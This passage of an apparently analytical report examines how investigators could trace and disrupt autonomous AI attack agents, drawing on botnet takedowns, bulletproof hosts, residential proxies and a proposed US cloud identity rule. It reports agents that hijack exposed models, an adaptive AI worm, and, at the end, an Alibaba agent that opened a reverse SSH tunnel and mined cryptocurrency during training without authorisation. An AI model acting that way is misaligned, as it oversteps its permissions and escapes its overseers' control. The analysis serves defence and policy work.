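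In its 2017 action against the Kelihos botnet, the US Department of Justice told the court that earlier seizures of this kind had "successfully crippled" their targets. The department was asking for another such order, so it had an incentive to describe the record favorably. But it also had a sound reason to seize Kelihos, because another criminal could have taken over the machines after Spanish police arrested the botnet's operator, Peter Levashov, while he was on holiday.

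The takedown of the Emotet botnet had a less lasting effect. Police in several countries took over the botnet in January 2021, and Newman (2021), in *Affidavit in Support of an Application Under Rule 41(b)(6)(B)*, asked for permission to reach infected American computers the following month. By November of that year, criminals were distributing a new version. The takedown gave victims several months of relief but did not remove the people who could rebuild the botnet.

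The FBI has also used remote warrants where there was no botnet in the usual sense. In April 2021 the US Department of Justice obtained permission to remove web shells, small programs that give hackers continuing access, from Microsoft Exchange email servers (US Department of Justice, 2021). *Affidavit in Support of an Application Under Rule 41* (Forry) sought a warrant against the network of Snake, a Russian espionage program. Servers running copies of an agent might fall under Rule 41 if the agent had broken into them. If somebody had rented them legitimately, they would not be damaged computers under the rule, and investigators would need another legal basis.

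Conficker, a worm that appeared in November 2008, is the best evidence of how long infections can last. It spread to millions of Windows computers and generated lists of domain names each day, much as GameOver Zeus later did each week. Security companies and domain registries formed a working group that registered or blocked the names in advance. This kept the worm's controllers from using the botnet but left the machines infected.

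Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten examined the sinkhole records in *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (2015) and found nearly a million machines still infected six years later. They compared countries with and without national centres that help people clean their computers, and found that the centres had no visible effect. Other differences between countries, such as the use of unlicensed software, explained much more. Owners have little reason to act when an infection does them no obvious harm.

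Infosecurity Magazine's *International Law Enforcement Sinkhole GameOver Zeus and CryptoLocker Botnets* called the 2014 operation the most concerted of its kind since Conficker and predicted that its effects would be temporary. The effects on the criminals were temporary, but the operators did not recover the botnet.

European police have since moved towards repeated action. Operation Endgame, which Europol coordinates, targets the programs that criminals use to install other malware. In its first round, in May 2024, police arrested four people and took down or disrupted more than 100 servers. In the second, a year later, they took down about 300 servers and obtained arrest warrants for 20 suspects. That round again targeted Bumblebee and Trickbot, among others. In November 2025 police disrupted more than 1,000 servers and announced one arrest.

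Servers are evidently easier to reach than people. However, these cases don't give a reliable success rate, because police announce the operations that worked and seldom those they abandoned. Counts of servers and arrests are also hard to compare, because a criminal may replace 100 cheap servers in a week, while a single arrest may remove someone whose skills the group cannot easily replace.

### The malware agent of October 2026

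In October 2026 researchers at the security company Symantec reported an AI agent that breaks into other people's AI systems. Its makers designed it to carry out a complete cyberattack without human intervention, according to *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* (Poireault, 2026). *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (Markovic, 2026) reports that the agent takes over AI models that their owners have left exposed on the internet and uses them to steal credentials and mine cryptocurrency.

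The headlines and summaries of the press coverage name no operator. Markovic's summary attributes the agent only to "attackers". Antipov's (2026) Russian headline, *Один приказ, 100 тысяч действий*, translates as "One order, 100 thousand actions". *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet* (Fadilpašić, 2026) calls the agent "rogue", but an agent that carries out its makers' order has an operator who is hiding and has not escaped anyone's control.

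Somebody presumably expects to receive the cryptocurrency, which gives investigators a way to trace the operator that they wouldn't have with an abandoned worm. But an operator who gives one instruction and waits may leave hardly any messages. Much of the evidence against Bogachev's gang came from the tens of thousands of chat messages they exchanged while running their fraud.

The hijacked models might make up for some of this. An investigator who traces an attack to one of them will at first find a victim, as with the Modal customer in the Hugging Face case. But if the owner's server logs requests to the model, it may have recorded the agent's instructions and plans. The Brooklyn server was useful for much the same reason.

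Conventional malware already targets the same machines. Akamai, an internet security company, describes a cryptocurrency miner that infects exposed AI servers and sends its mining traffic through a peer-to-peer network, so the usual ways of blocking it don't work. The miner also limits its processor use so that owners are less likely to notice it, and none of this requires an AI model to make decisions.

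### Where an agent differs from a worm

An agent needs far more computing power than a worm. PlugX could run on almost any Windows computer, but an agent's model must fit in memory. Its size is roughly the number of parameters (the values it learned in training) times the bytes used to store each one. At one byte each, a model with 70 billion parameters needs about 70 gigabytes, more memory than most personal computers have.

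Small models fit more easily on a target machine. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 432*, describes a prototype attack program that used Phi-3-mini, a model with 3.8 billion parameters, on the machine it was attacking, so there was no outside server for police to seize. The experiment succeeded only with some help from its author, and Clark points out that most computers have neither a model installed nor a chip powerful enough to run one.

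An agent's need for computing power should help investigators. A worm can remain on a flash drive without using any, whereas an agent stops acting if it loses access to a model. Powerful machines are rarer than ordinary computers, and they usually belong to someone who pays a lot for them. An agent can partly avoid this problem by running its control program on a cheap server and using a model elsewhere, but then it depends on two machines, and investigators can look for either.

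Stolen computing could weaken this advantage. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, a paper from the University of Toronto, the University of Cambridge and other institutions, demonstrated a worm that ran open-weight models on the machines it had broken into and planned a different attack for each new target. Patching one flaw can stop a traditional worm, but this one could try another. According to Gizmodo, the test network included flaws common in companies, such as reused passwords. The network was isolated from the internet, so the experiment is better evidence that such a worm can spread than of how it would fare against active defenders.

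The methods that worked against GameOver Zeus and PlugX may not work against an agent that can change its behaviour. Researchers could predict GameOver Zeus's future domain names because a fixed rule generated them. Sekoia could take control of the PlugX botnet because every infected machine contacted the same address, and could clean the machines because the worm had a built-in delete command. An agent may have no fixed list of fallback addresses that researchers can calculate, and no command that makes it remove itself.

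The agent that made the "ZZZ" backup page on the German wiki adapted in this way on a small scale. A program like GameOver Zeus could have done this only if its author had foreseen that the moderator would delete pages in alphabetical order. An agent that lost a server might look for another host or change how its copies communicate, and investigators would learn its new plan only by watching it.

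This makes it risky to seize servers one at a time, since each seizure would warn the agent and leave it able to respond. The GameOver Zeus investigators prepared for months, then closed the main channels and the fallback together. To do the same to an agent, investigators would need to know most of its machines and accounts beforehand, and finding every copy is itself a hard problem.

The agent also keeps running while investigators prepare. The FBI watched the Brooklyn server for eight months while the gang continued to rob businesses, and the chats collected there helped to identify Bogachev and Penchukov. An agent that can copy itself or break into new machines may spread during those months, leaving more servers to seize. Investigators have a reason to wait if they suspect a hidden operator who might make a mistake, but much less to gain by waiting if they believe that nobody is in charge.

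## Stark Industries, 911 S5 and the sale of anonymous infrastructure

To seize an agent's servers, police need the hosting provider's cooperation or a way into the building. Some providers make a business of renting out servers where police have neither. Bulletproof hosting providers knowingly ignore abuse complaints and police requests. Residential proxy services sell another kind of anonymity by routing customers' traffic through strangers' home internet connections.

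Police and governments acted against both businesses many times between 2019 and 2026. They usually identified the owners, but several of the networks soon reappeared under other names.

### How the business works

A hosting company needs machines in a data centre, a block of IP addresses and an upstream provider, which is a larger network that connects it to the rest of the internet. It can lease all of these, often from companies that lease them from someone else. An investigator who looks up an IP address may therefore find a firm that has never dealt with the person using that address.

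Reselling adds another layer between the investigator and the customer. NCSC-NZ's *Bulletproof Defense* (2025), guidance that New Zealand's cyber security agency issued with American and other partners, warns that bulletproof hosts increasingly resell servers they have leased or stolen from lawful providers, who may not know. A reputable cloud company might then answer an investigator promptly but have only the reseller's name, though it could still switch the machine off.

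Shell companies give a hosting business a legal name to put on contracts and registry entries. Several hosts in this section had a British shell company, although their operators were in Russia or Moldova.

Criminals pay for these services partly because few of them can run secure infrastructure themselves, according to the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *“Bulletproof” hosting providers* (2025). A capable agent might not need that help, but it would still need somebody's machines, and its technical skill would not make a lawful host ignore the police.

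Even a bulletproof host has to bill its customers. The Record reports that one manager at Media Land, a Russian host, was allegedly responsible for collecting payments and coordinating services with criminals. Police who seize a host's systems may find customer records that the host would never have handed over.

Some customers choose these hosts for reasons other than anonymity. In an unverified comment on a KrebsOnSecurity article, one customer said they had rented from PQ Hosting, the company behind Stark Industries, because it advertised everywhere. They said the company later suspended their account and asked for proof of identity. An agent's presence on such a host is therefore weak evidence that its operator wants to stay anonymous.

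### Stark Industries changes its name

Stark Industries Solutions was registered in Britain on 10 February 2022, two weeks before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. It sold virtual servers, proxies and VPNs, which hide a user's address behind the VPN company's. *One Step Ahead*, a report by the security company Recorded Future, describes Stark as a front for PQ Hosting, which belonged to the Moldovan brothers Ivan and Iurie Neculiti. Ivan Neculiti called Stark a "white label" brand, meaning that resellers could offer PQ Hosting's servers without PQ Hosting dealing with their customers.

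The pro-Russian group NoName057(16) used Stark's network to flood websites with traffic until they failed. Recorded Future also links the network to the criminal group FIN7 and to state-sponsored operations from Russia, Iran, North Korea and China.

The EU sanctioned Stark and both brothers on 20 May 2025, which made it illegal to provide them with money or other economic resources. Recorded Future used public registry entries to reconstruct what happened to the network around that date:

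| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 13 April | Stark transfers most of the address blocks that UFO Hosting, a new Russian company, later uses |
| 8 May | Radio Free Europe's Moldovan service reports, from a leaked document, that the EU plans to sanction the brothers |
| 13–16 May | PQ Hosting Plus, a new entry in the registry, takes over Stark's network number |
| 20 May | The EU sanctions take effect |
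| 29 May | PQ Hosting announces that it has become THE.Hosting, and address blocks start moving to WorkTitans, a Dutch company that presented itself as a recruitment firm |
| 23–24 June | WorkTitans registers a network number of its own |

The leak gave the brothers 12 days' warning, but it cannot explain the transfers in April. Recorded Future thinks they may have expected sanctions by then. A company might also separate its Russian business for other reasons.

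The new names did little to hide the connection. The same email address had editing rights over the registry entries of PQ Hosting, UFO Hosting and THE.Hosting. It belonged to a Russian network operator with links to a firm that sells registration services, so by itself it might show only that the companies used the same agent. Stark's own address blocks also moved to the new companies, which is much better evidence of a connection.

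The sanctions had gaps. The EU's *Council Decision (CFSP) 2025/966* (2025) calls Stark a "maildrop company" and says the brothers ran it through PQ Hosting. But it does not list PQ Hosting separately or mention MIRhosting, a Dutch company that provided one of Stark's two main connections to the internet. The journalist Brian Krebs had reported this connection a year earlier.

KrebsOnSecurity's *Bulletproof Host Stark Industries Evades EU Sanctions* (2025) linked WorkTitans to Youssef Zinad without police powers, using company records, an email address and a phone number. MIRhosting's owner, Andrey Nesterenko, had earlier introduced Zinad as part of his legal team.

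Recorded Future judged the sanctions "largely ineffective" because the service continued without lasting disruption. But one reader of Krebs's article, who runs servers, had seen much less malicious traffic from Stark's network and no matching increase from its successors, and suspected that customers had moved to unrelated hosts. One person's logs are weak evidence, and even if the suspicion is right, the customers still found hosting elsewhere.

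Attackers were apparently still using the network that November. The newspaper de Volkskrant reported that pro-Russian attackers who targeted the Danish government in the week of the country's local elections had relied on WorkTitans and MIRhosting more than any other networks. MIRhosting said it had found no unusual traffic and received no complaints.

On 18 May 2026 the Dutch financial crime agency, FIOD, arrested Nesterenko and Zinad, searched two data centres and seized more than 800 servers, as KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reports. Help Net Security's *Authorities seize 800 servers used for cyberattacks and disinformation* quotes the agency as saying that a Dutch company received much of the sanctioned firm's infrastructure and served as a front for it.

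Nesterenko denies evading sanctions and says the hardware and customers had moved to WorkTitans before the sanctions. The registry shows address blocks moving there only afterwards. This casts some doubt on his account but doesn't refute it, since a company can sell machines and contracts without updating a registry.

THE.Hosting told customers that the data on the seized servers was lost. If an agent had been running on one of those servers, the raid would have stopped that copy, and the police would have had the server's disk without needing the customer's name. It would also have cut off any lawful customers on the same machines.

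The arrests make the sanctions look better than they did in 2025. The sanctions made it a crime to help Stark, and Dutch investigators used that law a year later, although the sanctions did not stop Stark from moving. An operator who needed a server for only a few weeks would have been unaffected.

### Aeza, Media Land and the limits of a sanctions list

The United States sanctioned Aeza, a host in St Petersburg, on 1 July 2025 for hosting ransomware, password-stealing programs and BlackSprut, a Russian drug market. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Global Bulletproof Hosting Service Enabling Cybercriminals and Technology Theft* says Aeza used its British branch to lease IP addresses to criminals.

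By 20 July, some of Aeza's IP addresses were on a network with a ten-day-old number, according to the security company Silent Push. The United States and Britain did not sanction Hypercore, the new British front company, until November. They also sanctioned Aeza's new director and sister companies in Serbia and Uzbekistan, Cybersecurity Dive reports.

American sanctions automatically cover any company in which sanctioned people own at least half. A new company with a different owner on paper can therefore keep trading until investigators establish who controls it. Until then, banks and data centres have no sanctioned name to check for.

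Qurium, a Swedish nonprofit that investigates online disinformation, found that Aeza and a linked network had grown from 6,400 addresses at the end of 2022 to about 135,000 four years later. Antipov (2026), in *Семь бед — один ребрендинг*, gives 137,000, which is what the 536 blocks would hold at 256 addresses each. This growth shows that the business survived, but it doesn't show that sanctions had no effect. The count starts two and a half years before the first sanctions, so some of the growth may have come before them.

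Aeza also depended on companies in countries that had not sanctioned it. Recorded Future's *Malicious Infrastructure Finds Stability with aurologic GmbH* describes how a German upstream provider kept Aeza connected despite American and British sanctions. The EU had not sanctioned Aeza when the investigative outlet VSquare covered it, so the German provider had no EU sanctions to comply with. Upstream providers are a promising target because a host can change its name in a day but still needs an upstream provider to reach the internet.

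Governments have coordinated better against Media Land. American officials had been investigating its managers since 2019, according to CyberScoop's *Russian trio indicted for allegedly running bulletproof hosting providers that spurred cybercrime*. The United States and Britain sanctioned the company in November 2025, and Australia joined in part. The EU followed on 13 July 2026, the first time it had coordinated the timing of cyber sanctions with Britain, as InternetUA's *ЄС запровадив санкції проти низки росіян і компаній за кібератаки* (2026) reports.

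The next day American prosecutors unsealed an indictment from December 2024. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Russian Nationals and Two Companies Indicted for International Cybercrimes* lists 42 victims in 21 states, with losses of more than $62 million. It announces a reward of up to $10 million for information about the defendants' links to foreign governments, but no arrests. All three defendants live in St Petersburg, where they are as hard to arrest as Bogachev was in Anapa. However, some of Media Land's infrastructure was in Finland, the Netherlands and the United States, where local police could reach it.

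Russian police arrested two of Aeza's owners over the drug market, according to the U.S. Department of the Treasury. The case suggests that Russian hosting companies have less protection when they help sell drugs in Russia than when their customers attack foreign companies.

Private victims have had little success either. In November 2025 the American broadcaster DISH won a judgment of about $42 million against Virtual Systems, a Ukrainian host that it accused of ignoring more than 500 complaints about pirated television. Van der Sar reports in *Judge Won't Let 'DMCA-Ignored' Host Use Cox Ruling to Escape $42m Judgment* that the court has since refused to cancel the judgment, but the company still welcomes pirate broadcasters' business on its website.

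### CyberBunker and other raids

CyberBunker operated from a former military bunker in the German town of Traben-Trarbach. Its customers included Wall Street Market, then one of the largest illegal marketplaces on the dark web. In September 2019, after several years of investigation, about 650 police officers took part in an operation against CyberBunker and seized some 400 servers.

A court in Trier convicted eight people in December 2021 of belonging to a criminal organisation and sentenced the leader to five years and nine months in prison. It acquitted them of aiding the roughly 249,000 crimes that prosecutors attributed to customers, because prosecutors could not show that the defendants knew about particular offences. Germany's Federal Court of Justice largely upheld the verdict in 2023.

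The acquittal shows one reason it is difficult to prosecute a host for what an agent does on its servers. The host may not know that the agent exists, and a host that avoids learning about its customers can defend itself more easily. The Dutch case against WorkTitans and MIRhosting partly avoids this problem because the alleged crime is supplying a sanctioned company, regardless of what its customers were doing.

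The raid closed CyberBunker for good, but none of the sanctions did that to Stark or Aeza. The raid did not clean the computers that CyberBunker's customers had infected. In 2020, researchers monitoring CyberBunker's old IP addresses found some of those computers still trying to connect to their controllers.

Dutch police also seized 127 servers in Amsterdam from Zservers, a Russian host, on 12 February 2025 after investigating for more than a year, according to Security Affairs' *Dutch Police shut down bulletproof hosting provider Zservers and seized 127 servers*. Zservers' customers included the ransomware groups Conti and LockBit, and one server held hacking tools. Britain sanctioned Zservers, six of its members and its British front company, XHOST, the same month, according to the UK government's *New UK sanctions target Russian cybercrime network*. Seizing the servers gave police evidence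 about customers that sanctions could not have provided.

In October 2026 an operation against the host Virtualine disabled most of its servers, and the FBI seized its main domain, according to CNews' *Выведен из строя знаменитый «пуленепробиваемый» хостинг. Домен изъят ФБР* (2026). It is too early to tell whether the business will return. Stark took nine days to announce a new name, but unlike Virtualine, it had kept its machines.

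Police could seize these servers because they were in countries where police could get a warrant. Bulletproof hosts often use data centres in western Europe, where connections are fast and many of their customers' targets are nearby. Local police may therefore be able to seize the machine running an agent even when its owner is out of reach.

### 911 S5 and the borrowed home address

The 911 S5 service sold access to home computers from 2014 to July 2022. According to the American authorities, its administrator, YunHe Wang, spread the software that enabled this access through free VPN programs such as MaskVPN and DewVPN and through pirated software. People who installed these programs did not know that strangers could send traffic through their Windows computers. A customer who paid for a home computer's IP address appeared to be using the internet from that home.

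American prosecutors counted more than 19 million IP addresses in the 911 S5 network, including 613,841 in the United States. They said only that the number of computers was in the millions, because counting addresses overstates the number of machines, as it did with PlugX. They also traced about 560,000 fraudulent unemployment claims to these addresses, with confirmed losses of more than $5.9 billion, or roughly $10,500 per claim. Some of the fraudsters could presumably have used another proxy service, so closing 911 S5 earlier might not have prevented all of these losses. Wang allegedly earned about $99 million.

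Investigators came across 911 S5 while looking into orders placed with stolen cards at an online shop for American military families. Krebs named Wang as the apparent owner in July 2022. The service shut down later that month, and its operators said a hacker had destroyed its data. It returned the following year as CloudRouter.

Wang sold anonymity, but he seems to have hidden his customers better than himself. The US Treasury said that companies supplying the network's infrastructure listed him as the subscriber. He managed about 150 servers and rented about half of them from American providers, which have to answer American subpoenas and warrants. The ordinary step of asking a host for its customer's name therefore worked against him.

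Singapore police arrested Wang on 24 May 2024, and the FBI and its partners seized more than 70 servers and 23 domains. He faced up to 65 years in prison on charges of computer fraud, wire fraud conspiracy and money laundering conspiracy. In mid-2024 he was in custody in Singapore while the United States sought his extradition, and the charges were still unproven.

Proxy networks have since spread to other devices. Qurium traced a mass web-scraping campaign to Popa, a network that can relay traffic through smart televisions, streaming apps and VPN programs. Qurium found about 5,000 software samples with variants of the same design. In January 2026 Google took legal action against the domains used to control IPIDEA, another large network, and estimated that this had cut off millions of devices. As with a botnet, the owners of those devices may never remove the software, and someone else may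 eventually take control of it and use it.

### Tracing through a proxy

A residential proxy defeats the first step of a trace without falsifying any record. The victim's log contains a real address, the registry lists the right internet provider, and the provider identifies the household that was using the address. Police may then search the home of someone who installed a free VPN years ago.

To get further, investigators need to connect the traffic leaving the home with the traffic entering the proxy network. The householder can help by letting them examine the device. Its software has to get instructions from a controller, so investigators can watch which servers it contacts or look for server addresses in the program's code. They can then ask the hosting companies to preserve those servers.

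The proxy company's servers may have logs that match each customer with a home IP address and a time. Several customers may be using the same home connection at once, so investigators also need the port number and exact time from the victim's log. Payment records can provide a name if the connection logs are gone. If the company kept neither, investigators may still record new traffic on a controller they have seized or have legal authority to monitor. An agent that is still running will keep producing traffic, whereas an operator who logs in once a month may not appear for weeks.

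These records lead to the proxy company's customer, who may be a reseller and may be connecting through another relay. It is often easier to trace an agent through the email address, model account and payment behind it, because these do not depend on the IP address it appears to use.

### Whether bulletproof hosts can run a capable model

Most of what these hosts sell is unsuitable for running a large model. Recorded Future mentions virtual servers, proxies and VPNs at Stark, and virtual and dedicated servers at UFO Hosting, but no graphics processors, the chips that most large models run on. This omission is only weak evidence that the hosts don't offer them, since a report on cybercrime would not need to list every product.

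Buying many powerful servers would also be a risky investment for a host that expects police raids. A server with eight of the best graphics processors can cost several hundred thousand dollars, and the host's traditional customers have little use for one because sending phishing emails or controlling a botnet takes very little computing power.

A model can run on ordinary processors, but slowly. A standard model has to read all its parameters from memory to produce each token (a word or part of one). A 70-gigabyte model on a server that reads 50 gigabytes per second would take 1.4 seconds per token, or about 12 minutes for a 500-token step. A graphics processor that reads 3,000 gigabytes per second could do the same step in about 12 seconds.

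The gap is smaller for many newer open-weight models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. If a model of the same size used a tenth of its parameters per token, the ordinary server would need a little over a minute per step. An agent could still send messages or rent another server at that speed, but it would be at a disadvantage in a long break-in against defenders who respond quickly.

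If few bulletproof hosts have graphics processors, a capable agent on one of their servers probably uses a model running somewhere else, such as at an AI company, at a lawful cloud provider or on a hijacked machine. Investigators could then stop the agent, at least temporarily, by cutting off its access to the model, even if the host ignored them. To find the model, they would need to trace the server's outgoing connections, which an upstream provider may be able to see.

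Resale complicates this because a bulletproof host could lease graphics processors from a lawful cloud company and rent them out again, as it already does with ordinary servers. The cloud company could switch them off when investigators asked, but the account would be in the reseller's name, or whatever name the reseller had given.

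## The proposed US identity check for cloud customers

An American cloud company that receives a subpoena has to hand over its customer's name, but it may never have checked whether the name is real. In January 2024 the US Department of Commerce proposed that cloud companies verify their foreign customers, much as banks do. The proposal has apparently never taken effect. It would make some agents easier to trace, mainly those whose operators are foreign and not very careful.

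### Who would have to identify themselves

The Bureau of Industry and Security's proposal, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), rests on two executive orders. President Trump signed the first, Executive Order 13984, on 19 January 2021. It required the Commerce Department to propose identity checks on foreigners who rent "infrastructure as a service", meaning computing on which customers can run software of their choice. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, on AI, added checks by foreign resellers and reports on the training of large models in October 2023.

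The department mainly argued that attackers rent American servers briefly and quickly replace them, so investigators struggle to keep up. Foreign resellers make this worse because they may not know who their customers are.

The definition covers virtual servers, whole physical machines, proxy services and free trials, regardless of size. An AI company that only answers requests to its own model would probably not be covered, because its customers cannot install software on its machines.

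Before opening an account for a foreign customer, a provider would have to obtain the customer's name, address, email address, telephone number and means of payment, including any cryptocurrency wallet. If the customer was a company, the provider would also have to identify each beneficial owner, meaning anyone who owns at least 25% of the company or exercises substantial control over it. Providers could verify identities with documents, other methods or both, as long as they could form a "reasonable belief" about who the customer was. The department left out national identification numbers because it thought checking them would be too burdensome.

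Providers would also have to record the IP addresses from which a foreign customer used or managed the account, with the date and time of each access. They would keep these records for two years after the customer closed or last used the account. This may be the most useful part of the proposal for investigators, because hosts may otherwise delete login records before anyone asks for them.

Providers would not have to verify Americans' identities, since the first order concerns foreign threats. They would only have to collect enough information to tell Americans from foreigners, and use "reasonable due diligence" when a customer claimed to be American. The proposal counts anyone in the United States as a US person.

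Foreign resellers of American cloud services would have to run the same checks, and the American provider would have to make sure they did. A provider that knew a reseller had not corrected its failings would have to end the relationship within 30 days. This would help when resale leaves a reputable cloud company with only the reseller's name. However, the proposal does not treat an American provider's foreign subsidiaries as American providers, and it does not cover foreign hosts that have no American supplier.

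### The exemption and the training report

A provider could avoid the identity checks by running an approved programme to prevent abuse. The programme would have to define "red flags", such as suspicious identity documents or unusual account activity, then detect them and respond. The provider might respond by watching the account, contacting the customer, closing the account or notifying the police. When deciding whether to grant an exemption, the department would consider whether the provider voluntarily helped investigators and shared information about threats with other providers.

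Even an exempt provider would have to tell the department within 15 days if it knew that a foreign customer was using its machines to train a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. The report would identify the customer and give the training dates and the estimated number of computing operations. The department planned to define the covered models in later notices. Until then, Biden's order set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations on a very large computing cluster.

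A separate power would let the department restrict or ban accounts for particular foreigners, or for customers in a particular country, if it found they were using American cloud services for cyberattacks.

### What has happened since

AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws, still listed the rule as proposed but not enacted in March 2025. The department does not appear to have finalised or withdrawn it since. In January 2025, Trump revoked Biden's order on AI, which had required the rules on training reports and foreign resellers. The revocation did not affect Trump's own 2021 order, so a later version of the identity check could still be based on it.

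American policy has since focused on Chinese access to advanced chips. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced the Cloud Security Act in June 2026. According to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026), the bill would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries to the Commerce Department.

A binding rule on remote access took effect on 19 November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the rule's purpose as stopping foreign customers from using data centres in third countries to get around limits on chip exports. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters need a licence for advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant"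 computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo.

The rule sets the limit at 12 million units of "total processing performance", roughly a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, scores about 15,800, so the limit equals about 760 H100s. Data centres will have to find out where their largest customers are based, but a customer renting a single server with eight H100s would use only about 1% of the limit.

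Neither the EU nor Britain has a general rule that makes hosting providers verify their customers. The EU's NIS2 Directive of 2022 requires domain name registries and registrars to keep accurate registration data and have procedures for verifying it, but does not require this of cloud companies. Under the EU's AI Act, the model's developer, rather than the cloud company, must notify the authorities when training reaches the threshold of 10²⁵ operations. British rules on cloud companies concern the security of their own services.

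China goes much further. Its Cybersecurity Law, in force since 2017, requires companies to obtain users' real identities before providing internet access, domain registration and several other services, and Chinese cloud companies ask for real-name registration. Some people still use accounts in other people's names. A law against telecoms fraud, in force since December 2022, bans the illegal sale and rental of phone cards, bank accounts and internet accounts.

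### The case for checking and the objections

In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), Egan and Heim argued for identity checks on the largest users of AI computing. They pointed out that governments can control rented computing more precisely than exported chips, because a provider can cut off a customer at any time but nobody can recall an exported chip. Providers would verify the identity of customers who used more than a set amount of computing power and report those who matched a government list of high-risk profiles. Providers already bill by the hour, so they could estimate how many operations a customer had run without looking at the customer's data.

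Egan and Heim also considered AI agents that seek computing power for themselves, as a computer worm might, and suggested verifying that every customer is a legitimate legal entity. They made this suggestion only in a footnote, and another footnote excludes running models, as opposed to developing them, from the paper's scope. A threshold high enough to spare ordinary customers would also miss most agents. The Commerce Department's identity check is better suited to tracing agents because it applies to even the smallest server.

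In 2021, the department had asked for comments on its plans and received 21. Commenters generally supported verifying customers, but many worried about the cost. The department later estimated that each check would take 20 minutes and cost about $39, and that the whole rule would cost the industry between roughly $270,000 and $172 million a year. The range is wide because the department did not know how many companies resell cloud services, so its estimates of the number of affected firms ran from 25 to 1,837.

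The high estimate is about $93,000 a year per firm, a serious expense for a small host. Most members of i2Coalition, an industry group, are small or medium-sized businesses (*Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition*, 2024). But even the high estimate assumes only 1,000 new foreign accounts per firm each year, which is surely too few for the largest cloud companies. Those companies would need to automate the checks, which might then cost much less than $39 each.

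Other commenters raised privacy concerns and wanted the rule to be consistent with European and Californian data protection law. The proposal would require providers to limit access to the records and protect them, for example with encryption. A collection of verified identities would still attract thieves, who could use the stolen details to pass checks at other companies.

Some commenters in 2021 argued that the checks would not work because malicious customers know how to avoid them. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) agreed, calling such checks costly and "ineffective at reducing abuse of IaaS [infrastructure as a service] at scale". It wanted the government to revise or rescind the 2021 order and encourage providers to detect abuse instead. The Chamber represents the companies that would pay for the checks, but this objection should be taken seriously.

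Commenters also warned that the power to ban foreign accounts could drive customers to foreign providers, and strict identity checks might do the same. The customers investigators most want to find are the most likely to leave for this reason. American companies would lose business, and American investigators would be slowed down by having to request records from abroad.

### What banks' experience suggests

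Banks and related businesses have checked identities for decades, so their record gives some idea of what to expect. For *Global Shell Games* (2014), the political scientists Findley, Nielson and Sharman posed as consultants who wanted to stay anonymous and emailed thousands of firms that set up companies for customers, in more than 180 countries. International standards called for these firms to identify their customers, but in nearly half of their replies the firms did not ask for proper identification, and in about a fifth they asked for no identity documents at all. Firms in rich countries, including the United States, did worse than firms in tax havens.

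Small cloud resellers have more in common with these firms than with large banks. Many would have little experience checking documents and a strong interest in making the sale. The rule's success would therefore depend heavily on whether the department inspected them.

Large banks can also fail to stop money laundering. TD Bank pleaded guilty in the United States in October 2024, after three money-laundering networks moved more than $670 million through its accounts. One network used accounts in other people's names and bribed employees with gift cards. The bank also left about 92% of its transaction volume unmonitored for several years, so it missed behaviour that should have looked suspicious whatever name was on the account.

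These are known failures, and nobody can count the criminals whom bank identity checks have deterred. The checks also let police trace many payments to a name, but they are better at identifying people who use their own accounts than at stopping people who use somebody else's.

### Testing the rule on an agent

Suppose an agent attacks a company from a server at an American provider that follows the proposed rule. What investigators learn from the provider depends on who controls the account:

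| Who controls the account | What the provider could tell investigators |
|---|---|
| A foreign operator using their own name | A verified name, payment details and login history |
| A foreign operator using a stolen identity | The wrong name, but a login history that may still be useful |
| An American operator | Whatever name the customer gave, and any logs the provider chose to keep |
| A foreign company that has not noticed what its agent is doing | The right company, which can probably stop the agent |
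| A bystander whose server the agent has broken into | The bystander's name |
| Nobody, because the agent opened the account itself | A false or borrowed identity, if the agent got through the check |

The rule would help most in the first and fourth cases. It might also stop an agent with no operator from opening an account, because the agent would have no identity documents of its own. But it wouldn't affect an account that a person opened properly before losing control of the agent, and an agent could look for a host that doesn't check identity.

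The training report would miss all of these agents because a strong open-weight model can run on a single server. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at half a byte each, needs about 500 gigabytes, which would fit in the 640 gigabytes of fast memory on a server with eight H100 chips.

Specialist cloud companies commonly charged $2 to $3 an hour for one H100 in 2025. At $2.50, the eight-chip server costs $20 an hour, or about $14,600 for a month of 730 hours. Prices change often, but even at twice the price, a small company or a moderately successful criminal group could afford it. An agent would have to earn about $480 a day to pay for the server. A smaller model on a single chip would cost about $1,800 a month.

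Together, the eight chips can perform at most about 8 × 10¹⁵ operations per second at the precision typically used for training. Over a month that comes to about 2 × 10²² operations, roughly one five-thousandth of the 10²⁶ threshold in Biden's order. The server would have to run at full speed for about 400 years to reach it.

The provider would still have nothing to report, because the proposal defines training as a process by which a model learns from data, and an agent that downloads a finished model and runs it is not training anything. The developer has already trained the model, perhaps in another country. Lowering the training threshold would not solve this. A threshold on running models would have to be very low to include one server, and it would then also include a great many ordinary businesses.

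### What a provider can notice

Monitoring how customers behave can reveal an agent that has passed every identity check. The best example is ROME, a programming agent trained by a team at Alibaba. The team's paper, *Let It Flow* (2025), describes the system that ran the agent's practice tasks in sandboxes. During training, the agent opened a reverse SSH tunnel, an encrypted outward connection that lets an outside computer reach into a protected one. It also mined cryptocurrency on some of the servers' graphics processors. It was not authorised to do either as part of its tasks.

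The first warning came from Alibaba Cloud's firewall, which flagged suspicious traffic from the training servers. The researchers at first suspected an ordinary break-in or a configuration error. When the alerts continued, they compared the alert times with records of the training runs and found that the alerts matched periods when the agent was using tools and running code.

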